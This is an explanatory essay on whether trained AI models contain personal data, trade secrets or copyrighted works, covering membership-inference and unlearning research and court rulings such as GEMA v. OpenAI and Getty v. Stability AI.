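Germany's federal data protection commissioner seems closer to the EDPB than to Hamburg. In announcing a public consultation, the commissioner said that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025). In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on coded comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy. It held that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. By the same reasoning, a model might be personal data for the company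 that trained it but not for every customer. The court does not appear to have ruled on model weights.

### Why a low average risk can mislead

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) measured how much the risk varies between patients in seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, eye scans, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. The attack was membership inference, which relies on models often being slightly more confident about records they were trained on.

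For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so each record was in the training set of about 100 models and missing from the other 100. They then compared the models' confidence in the correct answer for that record, on a logarithmic scale:

exposure = Φ((average with the record − average without it) / √(variance with + variance without))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident than one that wasn't. An exposure of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, and 1 means they are certain. If the two averages are two standard deviations apart, exposure is about 0.92. A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because identifying one record is enough.

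Across all the records in a dataset, the attack did little better than guessing. But in every dataset it was far more successful for a few patients, in some cases nearly perfect. An average can hide these patients. If one patient in 100 has an exposure of 1 and the rest have 0.5, the average is 0.505, so the model looks safe even though that one patient is still exposed.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, the share of patients with an exposure of 0.95 or more was zero for the smallest of four models, one in 10,000 for the next, one in 1,000 for the third and one in ten for the largest. The largest model also made much better diagnoses. This is what we would expect from Feldman's argument about memorisation.

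Under-represented groups often faced higher risk. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency records, those of patients with Medicaid (US insurance for people on low incomes) were 126% more common than in the dataset as a whole. Records of Black patients were 31% more common, and those of cancer patients 18%. Among the most exposed mammograms, those with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common as in the whole dataset, although the models had learned only to predict breast density. Group size explains part of this, but it correlated only weakly to moderately with risk.

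These scores are for a capable attacker who already has the patient's record and good reference models for comparison. In a more realistic test, the researchers attacked two public chest X-ray models using a single ready-made reference model, and scored 0.61 and 0.65 overall. Even these scores may partly reflect differences between hospitals, because the members and non-members came from different ones.

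Like all membership inference, the attack doesn't reconstruct any data, so its harm depends on who is in the training set. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether other attacks spread the risk as unevenly. Membership inference may be enough to fail the EDPB's test, because being in a cancer dataset is itself information about a person. A hospital could then fail the test because a few patients are at high risk, even if the average risk is low.

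### What erasure requires of a trained model

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. If the data can be recovered from a model, the company has to remove them from the weights or stop using the model, as well as deleting the original file.

Retraining without the person's records is the surest method but can take a lot of computation. Some companies could reduce this by training separate models on separate slices of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to imitate a retrained model, takes even less computation but is harder to verify.

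A regulator may also require a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over its use of customers' pictures. The company had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with those pictures.

Even full retraining can reveal what a company has removed. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, studied classifiers that had "forgotten" an entire class, such as one of ten digits. With white-box access, the attacker runs a pixel search for each class, with only a crude prior. The search succeeds for the remaining classes, but the model rarely becomes confident about the forgotten one. The attacker picks out any class whose best score is below

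average of the best scores − α × their standard deviation

where α sets how low a score must be to count.

With one forgotten class, the white-box attack correctly identified about 98% of classes as forgotten or kept, and nearly 100% when the owner had retrained from scratch. The black-box attack scored 77%, which Zheng and colleagues compare with 50% for random guessing. But 50% is too low a baseline, because an attacker who always answered that no class had been forgotten would be right about nine of the ten classes. Only the white-box result is convincing, and even that attack becomes much less accurate when more than four classes are forgotten.

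The leak comes from keeping an output for which the retrained model had no training examples. If a company retrains its face recogniser without Anna's photographs but leaves her name in the list of outputs, an attacker can discover that she was removed, though not what she looked like. Removing the output as well should prevent this attack. The result doesn't show that retraining leaves Anna's photographs in the weights, and it provides little evidence about deleting one photograph from a class that remains.

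Old copies are a bigger problem when a model is installed in cars or offered for download. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier attack that infers features of deleted data by comparing the model before and after unlearning. They consider this attack unrealistic because companies usually overwrite the old version. But a customer who has kept a copy can still make the comparison.

### When a training set is a trade secret

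A company's own training set may be a trade secret. US federal law, in 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), covers almost any kind of business or technical information, including compilations, if the owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

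The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets similar conditions in Article 2(1). The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive also protects a particular combination of known parts, so a collection of street scenes that anyone could have filmed can qualify because of how the company selected and labelled them.

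A competitor could argue that a company no longer takes reasonable measures to keep this collection secret if it ships a model that leaks it. Researchers have published inversion and extraction attacks for years, and a company that sells the weights without testing the model against them has in effect given the data to its customers.

The owner can reply that the law requires reasonable precautions, not perfect ones. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers working for an unknown client photographed the equipment in a DuPont chemical plant from the air before the plant had a roof. A US appeals court held that this could be an improper way to learn a trade secret, and that DuPont didn't have to cover the whole site during construction. The case only partly helps an automaker that sells customers access to its model, because DuPont wasn't selling access to its plant.

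The owner has a stronger case if it encrypted the weights, restricted their use by contract and tested the model before release. Its case is weaker if it fine-tuned a public chatbot on confidential documents, since checking for verbatim copies is now easy and well understood. A successful attack usually recovers only a few records, which may lose their protection while the rest of the collection remains secret.

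### Lawful reverse engineering or misappropriation?

US law excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court described reverse engineering as starting with a known product and working backward to the process that helped develop or make it. Model inversion fits this description well, because someone who buys a car, reads the weights and solves for the training pictures has worked backward from a product they own. The EU directive likewise allows people to study, take apart and test a product they lawfully possess.

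Access to the weights may itself be unlawful. Bribing a supplier's employee is plainly improper, and breaking encryption may violate other laws. A contract can also affect whether acquiring the secret is lawful. The EU exception does not cover anyone who has a valid legal duty not to acquire the secret. American courts have disagreed on whether breaking a contractual ban on reverse engineering is misappropriation.

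Even when anyone can query a model, the collection of data behind its answers may be secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program had collected more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could request a single quote, but a US appeals court held that copying so many could still be misappropriation of the underlying database. An attacker who sends millions of queries to a model might face the same argument, though the attacker would have to reconstruct entries that the program in *Compulife* could collect directly.

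No court appears to have decided whether model inversion is lawful reverse engineering, or whether selling a model that leaks its training data ends that data's secrecy. To win a trade-secret suit, a company might have to prove that a rival recovered its data from the model. If the data included people's faces or journeys, that proof would also help a privacy regulator show that the model was not anonymous.

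### Courts on copyrighted works in the weights

Courts in copyright cases have disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court treated both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions. A German exception for text and data mining covered copies made while preparing the training data but not training the model itself.

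Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, translates the court's central finding in GEMA v. OpenAI as "The song lyrics at issue are reproducibly fixed in the models." The court saw no need to establish exactly how memorisation works. The case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

The High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* a week earlier. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). This left a claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy". *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) notes that the judge accepted that something intangible can count as an article under this law. But the claim failed because the judge found that Stable Diffusion doesn't store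 or reproduce Getty's works, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week.

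The Munich court has since repeated its position in a case against Suno, an AI music company. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared memorisation with JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an imperfect version of a work. In The Freelance's view, this directly contradicts the Getty ruling. Suno has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

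The two courts reasoned differently, but they also had different facts. In Munich, simple prompts produced the lyrics. The London judge found no stored copies of Getty's pictures and limited her conclusion to the facts before her. Researchers have extracted near-identical copies of other training pictures from Stable Diffusion, so a claimant who could do the same with its own pictures would have a stronger case than Getty.

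Other disputes concern training or outputs rather than the weights. Taylor Wessing notes that the American court in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not analyse whether weights are copies, and treated memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for books. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (September 2026) reports a data owner's victory over a former legal-research rival in a case about copying for training. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles. The opinion doesn't bind the court.

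### What owners of data sets can claim

Under the Munich approach, an owner whose copyrighted text or pictures can be recovered from a rival's model can object to the model itself as well as to its outputs. The owner has to prove that the model contains particular works, and a general resemblance would not be enough. Verbatim text is good evidence, much stronger than a class representative. Owners could prepare by putting a few unique, invented records in their data, since it would be hard to explain as a coincidence if a model reproduced one.

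Copyright may not cover an automaker's most valuable recordings, because footage from a camera that runs automatically may involve no creative choices by a person. The EU gives companies that invest heavily in a database a separate right to protect it, but under its Data Act that right doesn't cover data generated by connected products, which would include recordings from customers' cars. Trade-secret law and contracts are the main protection for such data.

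The same rulings can also expose the model's owner to lawsuits. If an automaker installs a voice assistant that has memorised song lyrics, a German court could treat the copy of the model in each car as a copy of the lyrics.
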